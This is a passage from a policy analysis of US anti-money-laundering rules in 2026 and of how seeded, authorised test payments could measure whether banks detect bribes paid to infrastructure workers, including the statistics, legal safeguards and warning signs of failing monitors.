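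Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve, which did not join the other regulators' joint effort in April, published a similar proposal on 7 July. It also emphasizes higher-risk customers and systemic failures, but it would not require the Federal Reserve to consult FinCEN before taking major supervisory action.

A final rule that FinCEN announced on 11 August permanently exempts US companies from telling it who owns them. FinCEN's ownership database held about 16.4 million reports in March 2026, only some 15,000 of them from foreign companies, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026). Foley Hoag reports in *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) that FinCEN will delete what US persons submitted, and warns that foreign owners may be able to avoid reporting by forming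 a US company.

This doesn't change the chance that a bank notices the $8,000, but it makes it harder to reach the other workers in a plot. In the earlier example, a plot with five workers avoided exposure 77 percent of the time if half of the detections led to the other workers. If only a quarter did, it would avoid exposure 88 percent of the time. Investigators can still ask the payer's bank who owns the company, but they have to know which bank that is.

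Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that the abandoned plan for a $250 record-keeping threshold was six years old and would also have covered cryptocurrency. Friling Law's *Weekly Regulatory Update* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 6 November, three days earlier than EconoTimes did.

The proposed lower threshold might have helped in a case like that of Wenheng Zhao, the sailor who spied for China. His payments averaged about $1,060. If they had come by transfer from abroad, they would have fallen below the existing $3,000 threshold but above the proposed one. Withdrawing the proposal left the existing rules unchanged.

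The September statement clarifies that banks may discuss suspicious activity with customers as long as they do not disclose a SAR. A reviewer can therefore ask the technician where the $8,000 came from. This would reduce false alarms, since an honest technician could explain the money with a receipt for the motorcycle. But the question would also alert a corrupt technician, who might then open the gate sooner.

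### Measuring detection directly

All these judgements rest on guesses about how often banks notice bribes. Seeded test payments, which are authorised, harmless payments made to look suspicious, could replace some of those guesses with measurements. Testers know how many they sent, so they can calculate the share that banks detect, which is impossible with real bribes.

Other security services already use covert tests. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The best model from finance is *Global Shell Games* (2012), in which Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients establish who those clients are, as international standards require.

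Researchers posing as consultants who wanted a company with a confidential owner sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the identification standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, so reputation was a poor guide to compliance.

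The researchers also chose at random which email each firm received, so they could attribute systematic differences in the replies to the emails. Some emails described a client who posed no obvious risk, while others fitted the profile of a corrupt official or a terrorist financier. Firms were often remarkably insensitive to obvious risks. Mentioning the rules did not make them more likely to comply, but offering to pay extra made them much less likely to ask for certified documents.

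A test of banks should copy this comparison. Half of the test payments could imitate bribes, and the other half could be equally large but have an ordinary explanation, such as a relative's contribution to a new roof. If banks flag both kinds equally often, they are reacting to the size of the payment rather than to signs of corruption. If the true alert rates were 10 percent for imitation bribes and 1 percent for ordinary payments, about 100 payments of each kind would usually be enough to show the difference.

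Many firms in the shell company study never answered, and their silence is hard to interpret because some of them may have been turning away a suspicious client. Silence from banks is even harder to interpret, because a bank that files a SAR on the technician is not allowed to say so. A power company that sent test payments by itself would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the bank had missed or reported them.

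### What 50 undetected payments would show

Suppose that testers send 50 payments and nobody detects any of them. This does not prove that the detection probability is zero. If each payment independently has probability *p* of detection, the chance that all *n* go undetected is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest detection probability that remains plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level:

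highest plausible *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 tests, the result is 5.8 percent, and the quick approximation 3 ÷ *n* gives 6 percent. The testers could rule out a monitor that catches one payment in ten, because it would miss all 50 only 0.5 percent of the time. They could not distinguish the 0.27 percent calculated for ordinary handling from the 2.4 percent for the direct route, because all 50 payments would go undetected 87 percent of the time at the lower rate and 30 percent of the time at the higher one.

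Lower detection probabilities take many more tests to rule out:

| Detection probability to rule out | Tests needed if none is detected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5.8% | 50 |
| 2.4% | 124 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.27% | About 1,110 |

Testing the stages separately is much cheaper. On the illustrative values, the bank's software flags 9 percent of the payments, so 50 tests should produce four or five alerts. If there were none, the assumed rate would almost certainly be too high, because a 9 percent rate would produce no alerts less than 1 percent of the time. If there were five, the true rate would probably be between 3 and 22 percent. That range is wide, but much narrower than the factor of 50 between the two guesses for the alert rate used earlier.

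Officials could test the last stage without making any payments, by placing 50 realistic mock reports among the real ones and recording how many reach the right person and how quickly. At a detection rate of 0.27 percent, testing the whole process at once would take about 1,850 payments to produce five detections.

As with repeated bribes, the tests may not be independent. Fifty payments to similar accounts at one bank may amount to a single test. If testers sent ten payments to each of five banks, and each bank either always or never noticed this kind of payment, the effective sample would be five. Zero detections would then show only that fewer than about 45 percent of banks notice such payments. Testers should therefore use many banks and vary the amounts, payment methods and account ages.

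### Who must know, and what the law allows

A realistic test needs volunteers who actually work in infrastructure and have received a salary in the same account for years. They have to agree in advance, because a SAR could remain on file under their name and the bank might close their account. The testers also need the following people to know:

- A senior person at each bank who does not handle alerts. This person can record what happened and keep the bank from closing a volunteer's account.
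- FinCEN and the bank's regulator, which can receive the results lawfully and mark any resulting SAR as a test.
- A contact in law enforcement who can stop an investigation before anyone searches a volunteer's home.
- One security manager at the power company, in case an investigator calls.

The staff who review alerts must not know when test payments will be made, and neither should those who adjust the software. If they expect test payments in a given month, they will be more careful than usual and the measured detection rate will be too high.

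Volunteers should also know what to do if the bank asks about the money. Falsely telling a bank that the money came from selling a motorcycle can be a crime, so either lawyers and the authorities must approve the cover story in writing or the volunteer must refuse to explain. The payments should come from lawful funds and not involve splitting up cash, because evading a currency report is an offence even if the cash is clean. Fifty payments of $8,000 require $400,000, which the volunteers return afterwards.

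US banks must already arrange independent tests of their AML programmes. The April proposal asks that these tests use objective criteria. According to National Law Review, a bank employee may conduct them if they are independent of the AML staff. Seeded payments would fit this description well, but FinCEN does not propose to require them or any other measurement of detection.

The proposal also gives banks a reason to avoid such tests. FinCEN warns that a bank's programme is not reasonably designed if its testing reveals a high-risk activity and the bank still treats that activity as low risk. A bank that finds it missed all 50 imitation bribes may therefore have to improve its monitoring or face a penalty, while a bank that never tests has no bad result to explain. Regulators could remove much of this problem by running the tests themselves or by promising not to punish a bank for a poor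 first result.

The results would also provide payments whose true nature is known, which machine-learning models lack. Banks should train their models on only some of these payments and keep the rest for testing. Otherwise a model may learn the testers' habits, such as always sending round sums on a Tuesday, and score well without getting better at detecting bribes.

### Signs that a monitor is failing

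The share of alerts that lead to a confirmed problem, together with the time each alert waits, is more informative than the number of alerts. If reviewers can handle 1,000 alerts a month and the software produces 2,000, half of them wait, and the chance of stopping a bribe in time falls. The US vetting agency's backlog, which tripled in one quarter, is a warning of this kind. A drop in alerts does not necessarily mean detection has improved either, since TD Bank reduced its alerts by removing rules.

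Missing feedback is harder to notice because nothing seems to go wrong. A manager can check for it by asking reviewers when they last learned that a report was right, or that an alert they closed involved a real crime. If nobody can remember a case, the reviewers have no way to improve. Congress intended its 2020 reform of the AML laws to give banks more routine feedback, but it has had little visible effect so far.

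The clearest warning sign is the absence of a tested detection rate. An operator may report how many transactions the monitor checked, how many alerts it raised and how quickly staff reviewed them, but all of these numbers can be excellent in a system that misses every bribe. A power company should ask how many seeded test payments have been run through the monitor, how many it caught and when the last test took place. Without a test, the company has no measured detection rate to put in its security plan.
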